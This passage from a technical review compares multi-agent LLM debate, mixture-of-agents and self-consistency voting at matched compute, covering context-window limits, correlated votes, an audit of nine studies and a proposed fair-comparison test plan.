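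Mixture-of-agents kept improving up to five models and four layers. The efficient settings were three models with two layers, four with three, and five with four. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that the method scales better than debate because each layer receives only the previous layer's output, whereas debaters accumulate a growing history. For budgets no larger than that of three single answers, they recommend self-consistency instead. Self-correction did worse than a single answer.

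They also sorted the questions by how often the model got them right in 20 separate attempts, then averaged accuracy over all the methods.

| Questions | Single answer (%) | At 15 to 20 times the cost (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (right more than 75% of the time) | 94.4 | 96.6 | 2.2 |
| Medium (25% to 75%) | 53.0 | 61.5 | 8.5 |
| Hard (less than 25%) | 8.4 | 17.4 | 9.0 |

Most of the extra computation on easy questions is therefore wasted, which supports using the selective systems described earlier. Hard questions gained the most, but more than four in five answers to them were still wrong. The averages combine all the methods, so they don't show that debate in particular helps with hard questions.

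Using a larger model improved accuracy more than any of these methods did. No setting with Llama 3.1 8B reached 53%, while a single answer from the 70B model scored 64.3% and took less time than some of the 8B settings. In the five-model mixture, a small model could write the final synthesis with little loss of accuracy (69.6%), but using small models in the earlier layers reduced accuracy to 52.9%. Adding two small models to a mixture of three large ones lowered accuracy from 70.1% to 67.5%.

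### One window for reading and thinking

Nguyen and colleagues start from a limit that running time doesn't include. Each agent has a window of *W* tokens, and its prompt, its peers' messages and its own reasoning must all fit inside. If the question has *q* tokens, each message has *m* and the instructions take up *c*, an agent in a team of *n* has

*g* = *W* − *q* − (*n* − 1)*m* − *c*

tokens left for thinking. In the experiments, messages averaged 320 tokens and the instructions took 64. With a 2,000-token window and a 128-token question, a lone agent has 1,808 tokens to think with, and each agent in a team of five has 528. In a team of seven, the question, instructions and messages would come to 2,112 tokens, more than the window holds.

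To find out what the lost room costs, Nguyen and colleagues cut off single agents at lengths from 64 to 4,096 tokens and measured their accuracy. The results follow an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = *p*ₘₐₓ × *g*^κ / (*g*^κ + *g*₀^κ).

Here *p*ₘₐₓ is the accuracy with no length limit, *g*₀ is the limit at which the agent reaches half of *p*ₘₐₓ, and κ sets how steeply accuracy rises. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the fitted values are 87.4%, 256 tokens and 6.9. The agent is close to its maximum accuracy at 528 tokens, but at 208 tokens its accuracy is only 17% because most solutions don't fit.

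The sudden drop is the main departure from earlier theory. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) combined correlated errors, imperfect messages and limited context windows in one model, and assumed that accuracy grows as a power of the computation spent. They tested the model only in simulations. When Nguyen and colleagues fitted a power law to their own measurements, its average error on held-out lengths was 11.7 points, compared with 3.6 for the S-shaped curve.

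### How many votes a team is worth

A larger team also gains less from voting than its size suggests, because its members make the same mistakes. The formula for correlated voters used earlier has a short derivation, which *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out. Score a right vote as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and suppose that each is right with probability *p*. Each vote has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If any two votes have a correlation of *c*, the average of *n* votes has a variance of

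*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + *c*(*n* − 1)) / *n*.

With independent votes, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the number of votes. The team's average is therefore as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + *c*(*n* − 1))

independent votes. If *c* is 0.3, five agents count as 5/2.2 = 2.3 votes, ten count as 2.7 and 30 count as 3.1. However many agents join, the total never exceeds 1/0.3 = 3.3.

Nguyen and colleagues measured correlations between 0.34 and 0.80 in their agents' independent first answers, which puts the ceiling at 2.9 votes for the lowest correlation and 1.25 for the highest. Correlations were lowest on grade-school problems and highest on competition mathematics. For a given model and task, the correlation hardly changed with the window or the team size, so a few independent answers per question are enough to estimate it.

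Using different models lowers the correlation but doesn't remove it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families as they decided whether one sentence follows from another. The two effective votes in the title correspond to an average correlation of about 0.44.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of up to 30 agents and measured how varied their answers were. On GSM-Hard, 30 debating copies of Qwen2.5-7B produced about as much variety as 1.8 independent agents, compared with about six when the agents revised alone. On multiple-choice questions, debating teams stayed near the equivalent of 1.2 independent agents. Combining three model families raised the debating teams' ceiling from 1.8 to 2.9 on GSM-Hard and from 1.2 to 1.9 on MMLU-Hard.

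But more variety didn't necessarily mean more right answers. Debate and self-correction had accuracies within five points of each other on all three tasks, because much of the extra variety on GSM-Hard was different wrong numbers.

### The best team size

Nguyen and colleagues combine the shrinking room and the limited value of extra votes in one measure, δ × √(effective votes), where δ is an agent's chance of giving the right answer minus its chance of giving the most common wrong one. The team's vote becomes more reliable as this product increases, so the best team has the highest product.

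The values below use the fitted curve for Qwen on GSM8K, a 2,000-token window and a correlation of 0.35. They also assume that 40% of an agent's wrong answers are the most common wrong answer, which is close to the measured share.

| Agents | Tokens left to think | Accuracy of each agent (%) | δ | Effective votes | δ × √(effective votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,808 | 87.4 | 0.82 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
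| 3 | 1,168 | 87.4 | 0.82 | 1.8 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 528 | 86.8 | 0.82 | 2.1 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 208 | 16.8 | −0.16 | 2.2 | −0.24 |
| 8 | 64 (minimum) | 0.0 | −0.40 | 2.3 | −0.61 |

The team performs best with five agents and much worse with six. Going from three agents to five adds only a third of an effective vote, so a cautious designer would leave some margin before the drop. A larger window allows larger teams. If reading took up none of the window, the largest team would always be best under the model, although votes beyond the first few would add very little.

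With the formula, a designer can choose the team size without running a debate. Nguyen and colleagues compared selection methods that could each use one or two million tokens for calibration. The sizes chosen by their formula scored on average 1.4 points below the best possible choice. Always using one agent scored 4.1 points below it, and always using the largest team scored 26.8 points below. Methods that ran real debates fell short by between 2.7 and 7.4 points, because they had enough tokens to test only a few questions. With 16 million tokens, the best of these methods scored higher than the formula.

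The formula was unreliable on CommonsenseQA. For Gemma 3 12B, it correctly predicted whether a team would beat a single agent in only 24% of settings, compared with 81% over all models and tasks. No team beat the single agent there. The fitted curve was extremely steep and based on seven measured lengths, so a designer should check such a fit with a few real runs.

### Nine hundred and eighty comparisons

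The main experiment covered five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, four tasks, seven windows from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens, and teams of two to eight agents, for a total of 980 settings. Self-consistency used as many samples as the debate had agents, and each sample could use the whole window apart from the question and instructions. The debaters answered, read one another's answers and revised once.

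Self-consistency scored at least as high as debate in 915 settings. Its lead was statistically significant in 57% of all settings, while debate's lead was significant in 0.5%. In the remaining 42.5%, chance could explain the difference. A single agent matched or beat the debating team in 47% of settings.

The averages show that much of debate's loss came from teams that were too large for their windows.

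| Method | Average over all settings (%) | Average at debate's best team size for each window (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 69.3 | 69.4 |
| Debate | 55.0 | 67.8 |

The 14-point gap shrinks to 1.6 points when the team size suits the window, so the 93% figure includes many debates that a sensible designer wouldn't run. At 1,200 tokens, self-consistency led by 42 points, but in many of those settings the messages had filled the window and the debaters got the minimum of 64 tokens. Excluding these settings reduced the lead to 13.7 points.

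On GSM8K with Qwen, Nguyen and colleagues also tried windows of 6,000 to 32,000 tokens, with each method at its best size. Debate and voting both scored about 94% throughout, and no difference was larger than the variation between runs. But with 13 agents and 320-token answers, debate would process about 9.5 times as many tokens as a vote of 13, because every agent reads the other 12 answers before revising.

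Reading a peer's answer could still help if it made agents more accurate than they could ever be alone. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues gave agents 2,048 tokens for thinking and compared their accuracy with and without one peer's answer to read. Falcon3-7B gained 2.3 points on GSM8K and 4.1 on MMLU-Pro, while Qwen lost 2.0 and 3.8. In the model, a gain like Falcon's on MMLU-Pro, from 46.1% to 50.2%, offsets the space lost to reading if the debaters still reach 92% of the accuracy they would have with the whole window. But this assumes that reading doesn't make the agents' errors more alike. Debate beat the vote in only one of the 49 Falcon settings on MMLU-Pro.

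### Why the verdicts differ

The limited context window is the best-tested explanation for debate's heavy losses. Nguyen and colleagues raised the minimum number of tokens left for thinking in the worst setting, which had eight agents with 1,200 tokens each, and accuracy recovered. On GSM8K, accuracy was close to its maximum when that minimum was 512 tokens. Moving the question to the end of the prompt changed accuracy by less than a point on average, so the losses weren't simply due to agents losing track of the question. Ferreira and colleagues saw the same effect in a reasoning model, Qwen3.5-27B, whose score on GPQA rose from 24% with a 16,000-token window to 82% with a 131,000-token window.

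Nguyen and colleagues attribute the opposite result of Wunderlich and colleagues to this difference, since reading didn't reduce how much the agents could think in the latter experiment. This can explain only part of the disagreement, because removing the limit brought debate level with self-consistency on GSM8K but not ahead of it. However, the lead that Wunderlich and colleagues found for debate is small enough to be chance, so both experiments are compatible with a tie in accuracy when agents have ample room to think.

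Pricing explains less of the difference between the two results than it appears to. The 980 comparisons match the window and the number of agents but not the total cost, and debate made twice as many calls as self-consistency, so charging for those calls would make debate's result worse. Nguyen and colleagues also tried pricing output at up to four times as much as input, which favoured larger teams, but they used this test to study team size and did not repeat the comparison with self-consistency. The running-time estimate implies an output-to-input price ratio of 12.5, well outside that range.

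The tasks can't fully explain the opposite results either, because both teams used MMLU-Pro. On that benchmark, self-consistency beat debate with all five small models by 0.2 to 6.6 points, even at debate's best team sizes. Model size might matter more. The debate that beat self-consistency ran on a 70B model, while Nguyen and colleagues tested nothing larger than 12B. A stronger model may make better use of its peers' reasoning, but nobody has run the 70B model under a shared window or the small models under both budgets.

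Another untested difference is how the program extracts the final answer. Wunderlich and colleagues prompt the model for its choice at the end and take the option with the highest probability, so even unfinished reasoning produces an answer. In the other experiment, many responses contained no readable answer when thinking was tightly limited. Changing the answer extraction reversed the ranking of debate and voting in experiments by Choi and colleagues, so it could plausibly matter here. The sampling temperatures also differed, at 0.7 for the 70B model and 1.0 for the small ones, which may have made voting more useful for the small models.

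A decisive experiment would run one model on one set of questions, save every response, and apply each pricing method to those same runs. It would also need to repeat the debates, once with reading and writing sharing one context window and once with a separate allowance for each.

### Choosing a price

Someone who pays a provider per token should calculate costs from that provider's input and output rates, counting any hidden thinking tokens and applying any discount for repeated text. In the MMLU-Pro table, a debate costs somewhat more than ten samples when output is four times as expensive as input. The small mixture-of-agents costs less than half as much as ten samples, so it is the better design to try first on similar questions.

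Estimated running time better suits someone who runs a model on their own processors and wants to answer as many questions as possible. They should recalculate the ratio for their own hardware and for the number of texts it handles at once, because on a busy server the time needed to write a given amount of text is closer to the time needed to read it.

Running time in this sense adds up the work of all the agents, so it differs from waiting time. A user with a time limit cares about waiting time, which depends on how many answers have to follow one another. Ten independent samples can run at once and take about as long as the slowest one. A two-round debate needs two answers in sequence, and the four-layer mixture needs four. *M3MAD-Bench* timed GPT-4o mini through its commercial API and found that debates took considerably longer than the standard single-agent methods.

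Measured time isn't proportional to token count. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) reports both for debate and nine-sample self-consistency on economics questions. On Qwen3-8B, debate used 42% as many tokens as self-consistency but took 66% as long. On Gemma 3 4B, debate used 15% more tokens but took the same time. Someone with a strict deadline would therefore need to time both methods on the system they plan to use.

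The window model suits people whose hardware or documents leave little room, such as those running a small model on a device with limited memory. Most short questions fit easily into the windows of current models, and 1,200 tokens is an unusually tight limit. Space can still run short when agents pass on long reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues recommend a window at least as large as the number of agents times the number of rounds times the tokens each agent may write per turn. Three agents that write 10,000 tokens in each of three rounds would need room for 90,000, but far less if they shared only short final answers.

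## An audit of nine studies and rules for a fair comparison

A debate can take little time to run but use many tokens, so a fair comparison has to specify which resources it holds equal. In *PACE* (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation), Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sets out rules for what a comparison can show when only some resources are equal, then applies them to nine published studies and to new tests on a small open model.

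### Six resources and four kinds of baseline

Under these rules, researchers record six resources for both the debate and its baseline: thinking tokens, total tokens read and written, money, delay, independent samples, and calls to outside tools such as a program that runs tests. Three agents debating for two rounds make six model calls, but only the three first-round answers are independent samples.

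Researchers compare each resource separately, because there is no fixed rate for converting seconds into tokens. They also state whether the experiment held each resource equal, matched it roughly, only measured it or didn't report it. None of the nine studies controlled delay, so they can't show whether a team working in parallel reaches a given accuracy sooner than a single agent.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also sorts baselines into four kinds. The simplest is a single pass. The second combines several independent samples, usually by vote, without checking that both systems use equal resources. The third sets the same stated limit for both systems, such as a number of thinking tokens. The fourth measures the baseline's accuracy at many budgets and plots the results as a curve.

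### When a gain counts

Researchers declare which resources they will compare before they see any results. A gain for debate counts only if debate outscores a baseline that used at least as much of every declared resource. A baseline rules out the gain if it scored at least as well as debate and used no more of any declared resource. Any other result is inconclusive.

The rule treats wins and losses differently because beating a baseline that uses less computation may only show that more computation helps. Losing to such a baseline is more informative, since anyone with the debate's budget could have run the baseline instead. Even when a gain counts, it applies only to the baseline tested, because another way of using the same budget without communication might do better.

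This example is adapted from *PACE*, but the accuracies are invented. Three agents debate for two rounds and then vote. The prompt has 400 tokens and each answer has 100, so the debate uses 3,600 tokens. It scores 70%.

| Baseline | Tokens | Accuracy (%) | Conclusion about debate's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 500 | 60 | Undetermined |
| Vote of three | 1,500 | 68 | Undetermined |
| Vote of seven | 3,500 | 72 | Ruled out |

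If a vote of eight, at 4,000 tokens, had scored 68% and no cheaper baseline had reached 70%, the gain would have counted.

### What the audit found

The audit covers 516 configurations, each a combination of system, model, benchmark and budget. Six of the nine studies appear in earlier sections. Of the other three, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) mainly tested automatically designed teams and recorded their cost. Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested models that direct other agents, and Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave debate and self-consistency up to 16 answers each. The table shows the average difference between the multi-agent systems and their baselines.

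| Study | What the study matched | Configurations | Against a single pass (points) | Against a sampled or matched baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela | Thinking tokens | 96 | not used | −0.7 |
| Kim and colleagues | Steps | 18 | not used | −4.2 |
| Jwalapuram and colleagues | Nothing, but recorded cost | 107 | −0.7 | −4.1 |
| Choi and colleagues | Number of agents | 14 | +4.5 | −3.1 |
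| Wunderlich and colleagues | Running time, roughly | 2 | +6.4 | +2.0 |
| Ke and colleagues | Not reported | 29 | −2.8 | −7.0 |
| Yang, Yi and colleagues | Answers, roughly | 42 | not used | −2.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not reported | 180 | −5.8 | −7.3 |
| Smit and colleagues | Not reported | 28 | 0.0 | −2.1 |

Five studies compared the same multi-agent systems with both a single pass and a sampled baseline, giving 318 paired comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the single pass in 123 of them, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the sampled baseline. Only 15 of those 53 wins over the single pass were large enough to rule out chance.

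Across 474 comparisons with sampled or matched baselines, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average and were behind or tied in 74% of cases. By an approximate test, 171 differences clearly favored the baseline, 35 clearly favored the multi-agent system, and 268 could be due to chance. These figures exclude Wunderlich and colleagues, whose costs Sajjadi Mohammadabadi read from a curve.

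Half of these comparisons involve debate among peers or between opposing sides, and their average loss is 3.5 points. Without the two-sided design of Liang and colleagues, the average loss is about 2.2 points.

The rule excludes a gain in 356 of the 516 configurations, supports a gain in 51 and leaves 109 undetermined. These counts use the reported scores and ignore uncertainty. Of the 356 exclusions, 185 were made because a single pass did at least as well as debate, and the other 171 because a sampled or matched baseline did. Only 56 of those 171 losses were larger than chance would easily explain, so "ruled out" often overstates the evidence.

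### How far the average can be trusted

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five studies without a systematic search, then screened seven more papers and added four. Six of the nine are sceptical audits of multi-agent systems. The average loss describes only this collection and can't show how often such systems help in general. Over a third of the configurations come from Zhang and colleagues, and excluding those reduces the average loss from 4.2 points to 2.9.

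Some of the baselines and systems are also unrepresentative. Jwalapuram and colleagues report the best of several baseline scores, which puts the teams at a disadvantage. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AgentVerse running on Llama 3.1 8B scored between 5% and 25% on six benchmarks where the same model alone scored 40% to 86%. That looks more like a broken program than a weakness of debate. Leaving out the seven affected comparisons with self-consistency changes the overall average from −4.2 to −3.6 points.

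The audit's results also depend on which systems it includes. It uses only the orchestrated team on two software benchmarks from the work of Kim and colleagues, omitting their debating team and the financial research task where teams gained most. The average for Tran and Kiela includes their sequential design, which *PACE* itself classifies as one agent thinking longer. Their debates alone averaged a gain of 0.2 points, or a loss of 1.4 points without the smallest budget, which cut off the models' reasoning.

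Shared baselines make the evidence look more extensive than it is. The 318 paired comparisons use only 72 distinct pairs of baseline scores. Suppose a study compares ten systems with one baseline, and every score has the same variance. If the baseline happens to score two points too high, all ten differences come out two points too low. The correlation between any two differences is 0.5, so the variance of their average is

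1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5

times what a calculation for independent differences would give.

In a statistical model that groups comparisons by study, the estimated odds of a right answer are 18% lower for the multi-agent systems. If the baseline's accuracy is 50%, theirs would be 45%. For a new study of the same kind, the 95% prediction interval for their accuracy is 37% to 53%, so an average gain would not be surprising. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also calculated that two more studies with modest gains would make the overall loss statistically insignificant.

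### Debate and voting at equal token cost

The first new test compares voting with the debates described earlier, in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds. The model answered each of 250 questions 16 times independently. The first five answers served as round 1 of the debate, so debate and voting started from the same text. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi fitted a curve to the accuracy of votes over one to 16 answers to estimate how accurate voting is for a given number of tokens.

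| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 40.8 | 1,172 |
| Vote of 16 | 58.1 | 13,982 |
| Debate | 56.7 | 19,571 |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 55.0 | 19,144 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 50.8 | 13,409 |

Debate seems to gain 16 points over a single pass. Part of that gain comes from formatting, because 16% of single-pass responses contained no readable answer, compared with 4% of debate responses. Voting gained even more. Debate finished 1.5 points below the voting curve, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points below to 3.5 above, so debate could still have a small advantage.

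The debate used more tokens than all 16 samples, so the comparison required extending the curve beyond the data. With eight more samples, voting reached 59.3% and the gap widened to 2.6 points, but the interval still included zero. A vote on the debaters' first answers would have used 78% fewer tokens than the debate and lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, a difference that could also be due to chance.

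In the version with irrelevant messages, agents read answers to other questions instead of their peers' answers. They scored 1.7 points higher with the real messages, a difference of about four questions out of 250. Mixture-of-agents scored clearly lower than voting with the same budget, by 7.2 points (interval 2.8 to 11.8).

### When each agent holds part of the evidence

Agents that all read the same question have no new facts to share. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore built a second test where they do have new facts to share, using the hidden profile, a design Stasser and Titus published in 1985 to study discussion in human groups.

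Each of the 200 items has four candidates with scores from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, and the agents must find the candidate with the highest total. All five agents see the same four criteria, which favour a wrong candidate. The other six favour the right one, but each agent sees only two of them. On the six criteria each agent sees, the wrong candidate leads by six points. Over all ten criteria, the right candidate wins by 38 points to 32.

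| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per item |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5 | 777 |
| Vote of five, split evidence | 7.7 | 3,965 |
| Vote of 30, split evidence | 1.0 | 23,002 |
| Debate, split evidence | 18.2 | 23,604 |
| Debate with irrelevant messages, split evidence | 24.8 | 34,819 |
| Random choice | 25.0 | none |

Voting fails here by design. The wrong candidate is the most likely answer, so more votes make the result worse. Debate beat the fitted voting curve by 7.3 points (95% interval 2.4 to 12.2), but a stricter version of the curve cuts that lead to 3.5 points, which could be chance. Debate clearly beat the vote of 30, which used almost as many tokens, by 17.2 points, though Sajjadi Mohammadabadi added that comparison after the planned analysis.

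Yet debate scored below a random choice, and 6.5 points below debate with irrelevant messages, though the second difference isn't statistically significant. Debate's win over voting is therefore not evidence that the agents combined what they knew. When the evidence favors a wrong candidate, anything that makes agents abandon it can raise their score, even if they then guess. When an agent and all four of its peers had named the wrong candidate, the agent abandoned it only 4.4% of the time in real debate, compared with 63.0% after irrelevant messages.

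The agents usually couldn't have combined all their information, because they left facts out. They mentioned 63% of their private criteria in round 1, and every agent mentioned both of its own in only 12 of the 200 items. Debate was right on a third of those 12, so sharing the facts wasn't enough either. In another version, agents answered from partial evidence and then received all the evidence before round 2. They reached 81.5%, below the single agent that had everything from the start.

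A reasoning model did no better. DeepSeek-R1 14B solved all 50 test items when one agent had the full evidence and none when five agents debated with the evidence split among them. About 94% of its text was private thinking that the other agents never saw. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also cites a test of 15 models by Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in which groups with divided information scored 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents with complete information.

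### Three conditions under which an exchange could help

*PACE* identifies three conditions under which communication could add something that independent samples lack: evidence split among the agents, an outside checker, and less correlated errors. As far as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi knows, none of the 474 comparisons includes the controls needed to test any of these conditions.

When evidence is split among agents, their combined private information must add something about the answer that their shared information lacks. This is possible even when each piece looks useless on its own. Suppose three agents each hold a random 0 or 1, and the task is to say whether the sum is odd. Any one or two of the numbers give no clue, but all three determine the answer. To test this kind of debate, researchers need to compare it with a vote among agents given the same split evidence and with a single agent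 given all of it. If all the evidence fits in one prompt, the results above favour the single agent.

An outside checker can stop agents from replacing right answers with wrong ones. In the earlier example, a team that started at 80% gained 4 points from corrections in one round and lost 8 from harmful changes. If a checker accepts 90% of the corrections but only 20% of the harmful changes, the round adds 3.6 points and removes 1.6, so accuracy rises to 82%. If it accepts 45% of the harmful changes instead, accuracy stays at 80%.

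The baseline must have the same checker as the debate, or the test measures the tool instead of the debate. On one benchmark in the study by Jwalapuram and colleagues, a hand-built team with specialized tools scored 96.5%, while a vote of five answers without those tools scored 57.0%. In a small test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, three agents each knew one requirement of a Python task, and the same unit tests checked the programs in every version. Agents scored 8.7 points higher with real messages than with irrelevant ones over 80 tasks, but the interval includes zero (−1.3 to +18.8).

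Different models may make less correlated errors, but that doesn't guarantee a better answer. Mixing Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B reduced the correlation in correctness by 0.175 on 250 questions but improved the majority vote by only 0.3 points. A mixed debate should therefore be compared with a vote over the same models and with the best of those models on its own. Ferreira and colleagues ran the first comparison, and their mixed debates scored lower than the vote on average.

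### A test plan for three agents, two rounds and a judge

The plan below applies these rules to a debate between three copies of one model, with a judge that reads their final answers. It uses the 200-token prompt and 300-token answers from earlier examples. In round 2, each agent also rereads its own first answer, so that the version without peers differs only in leaving out the other agents' messages.

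As before, the first round uses 1,500 tokens. In round 2, each agent reads the prompt and three answers and writes a new answer, which takes 1,400 tokens, or 4,200 for all three agents. The judge uses another 1,400. The total is 7,100 tokens, the same number as 14.2 independent samples would use.

| Version | Calls | Tokens | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with judge | 7 | 7,100 | The system itself |
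| Vote on the first three answers | 3 | 1,500 | Whether anything after round 1 helps |
| Judge reads the first three answers | 4 | 2,900 | Whether the judge alone produces the gain |
| Agents revise alone, then judge | 7 | 5,300 | Whether a second look is enough |
| Agents read irrelevant answers, then judge | 7 | 7,100 | Whether the content of messages matters |
| Vote of 14 or 15 | 14 or 15 | 7,000 or 7,500 | Whether more samples do as well |
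| Judge reads 8 or 9 independent answers | 9 or 10 | 6,900 or 7,700 | Whether the judge does as well without debate |

The last two rows have two sizes because of the rule. The smaller version can rule out a gain, and the larger one can support one. One set of 15 independent answers covers both rows and also supplies the first round of the debate. These sizes are estimates, so researchers should measure the real token counts in a pilot run before fixing the sizes. Equal limits aren't enough, because the debates and votes of Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi used very different shares of the same allowance.

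**Researchers should fix the main comparison in advance.** For this design, the most useful comparison is between the debate and the same judge reading nine independent answers, which tests whether the agents' second round helps more than extra first answers. The researchers should also write down the model versions, prompts, temperatures, answer limits, treatment of unreadable answers and the smallest gain that would matter in practice. If the judge is a stronger model than the agents, its own single answer should be another baseline, and the declared resource should be money, because the two models' tokens have different prices.

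**Both sides should get the same tuning.** Researchers who try 20 debate prompts should also try 20 baseline prompts, choose the best of each on practice questions and run the final test on new ones. In a simulation by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi with no true difference between the systems, picking the best of 20 team designs on 100 questions and trusting that score produced a false win 24.6% of the time. Retesting the chosen design on new questions reduced this to 2.0%.

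**The placebo answers should match the real ones in token count.** These irrelevant answers should come from other questions in the same dataset, as in the experiment by Bertalanič and Fortuna. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi matched them by characters, and in the split-evidence test the placebo version used 48% more tokens than the real debate.

**Compare the systems question by question.** Suppose that on 1,000 questions the debate scores 73% and the baseline 70%. Treated as separate samples, the scores give a difference of 3 points with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 7.0. But if only the debate is right on 90 questions and only the baseline on 60, the paired interval is 0.6 to 5.4. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card and colleagues, 2020) describes as the standard choice for such data, uses only the questions on which the systems differ:

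(90 − 60)² / (90 + 60) = 6.0.

This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

With the same rate of disagreement, a paired test needs about 1,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, while an unpaired test needs about 3,550. The saving varies, and *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 over 40 comparisons. With only 100 questions, a common size in debate experiments, the true difference would have to be about 11 points for even a paired test to have the same chance of detecting it.

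Testing debate against several baselines also creates more chances for a false win. Holm's method, which the software library *evalci* (2026) applies automatically, corrects for this. With four comparisons, the smallest *p*-value must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. If the researchers repeat the whole experiment, they should group all the runs of a question together when they calculate uncertainty, because repeated answers to the same question aren't independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

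The same paper describes a useful way to measure noise by comparing two samples from the same system. Any difference between them is noise, which can be large. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) compared two equivalent set-ups on 100 customer-service tasks and found a difference of 10 points in one run and none in another.

A non-significant result isn't enough to conclude that debate doesn't help. If the researchers decided that a gain under 2 points wouldn't matter, they need the whole interval for the difference to lie below 2 points. The 250-question test above couldn't support that conclusion, because its interval extended to 3.5 points. Before concluding that the exchange itself helps, researchers should check that debate beats both the judge with nine independent answers and the version with irrelevant messages.

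**Researchers should publish enough for others to recalculate the result.** *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting paired differences with their standard errors and the correlation between the systems' scores. Researchers should also report every answer from every round, the prompts, the share of unreadable or cut-off answers, all six resources and the computation spent on tuning. They should mark an unmeasured resource as unknown rather than zero. For teams that can't carry out the full plan, *PACE* has a minimum version that keeps the resource record but needs only two baselines: a single pass and a vote on the debate's saved first answers.
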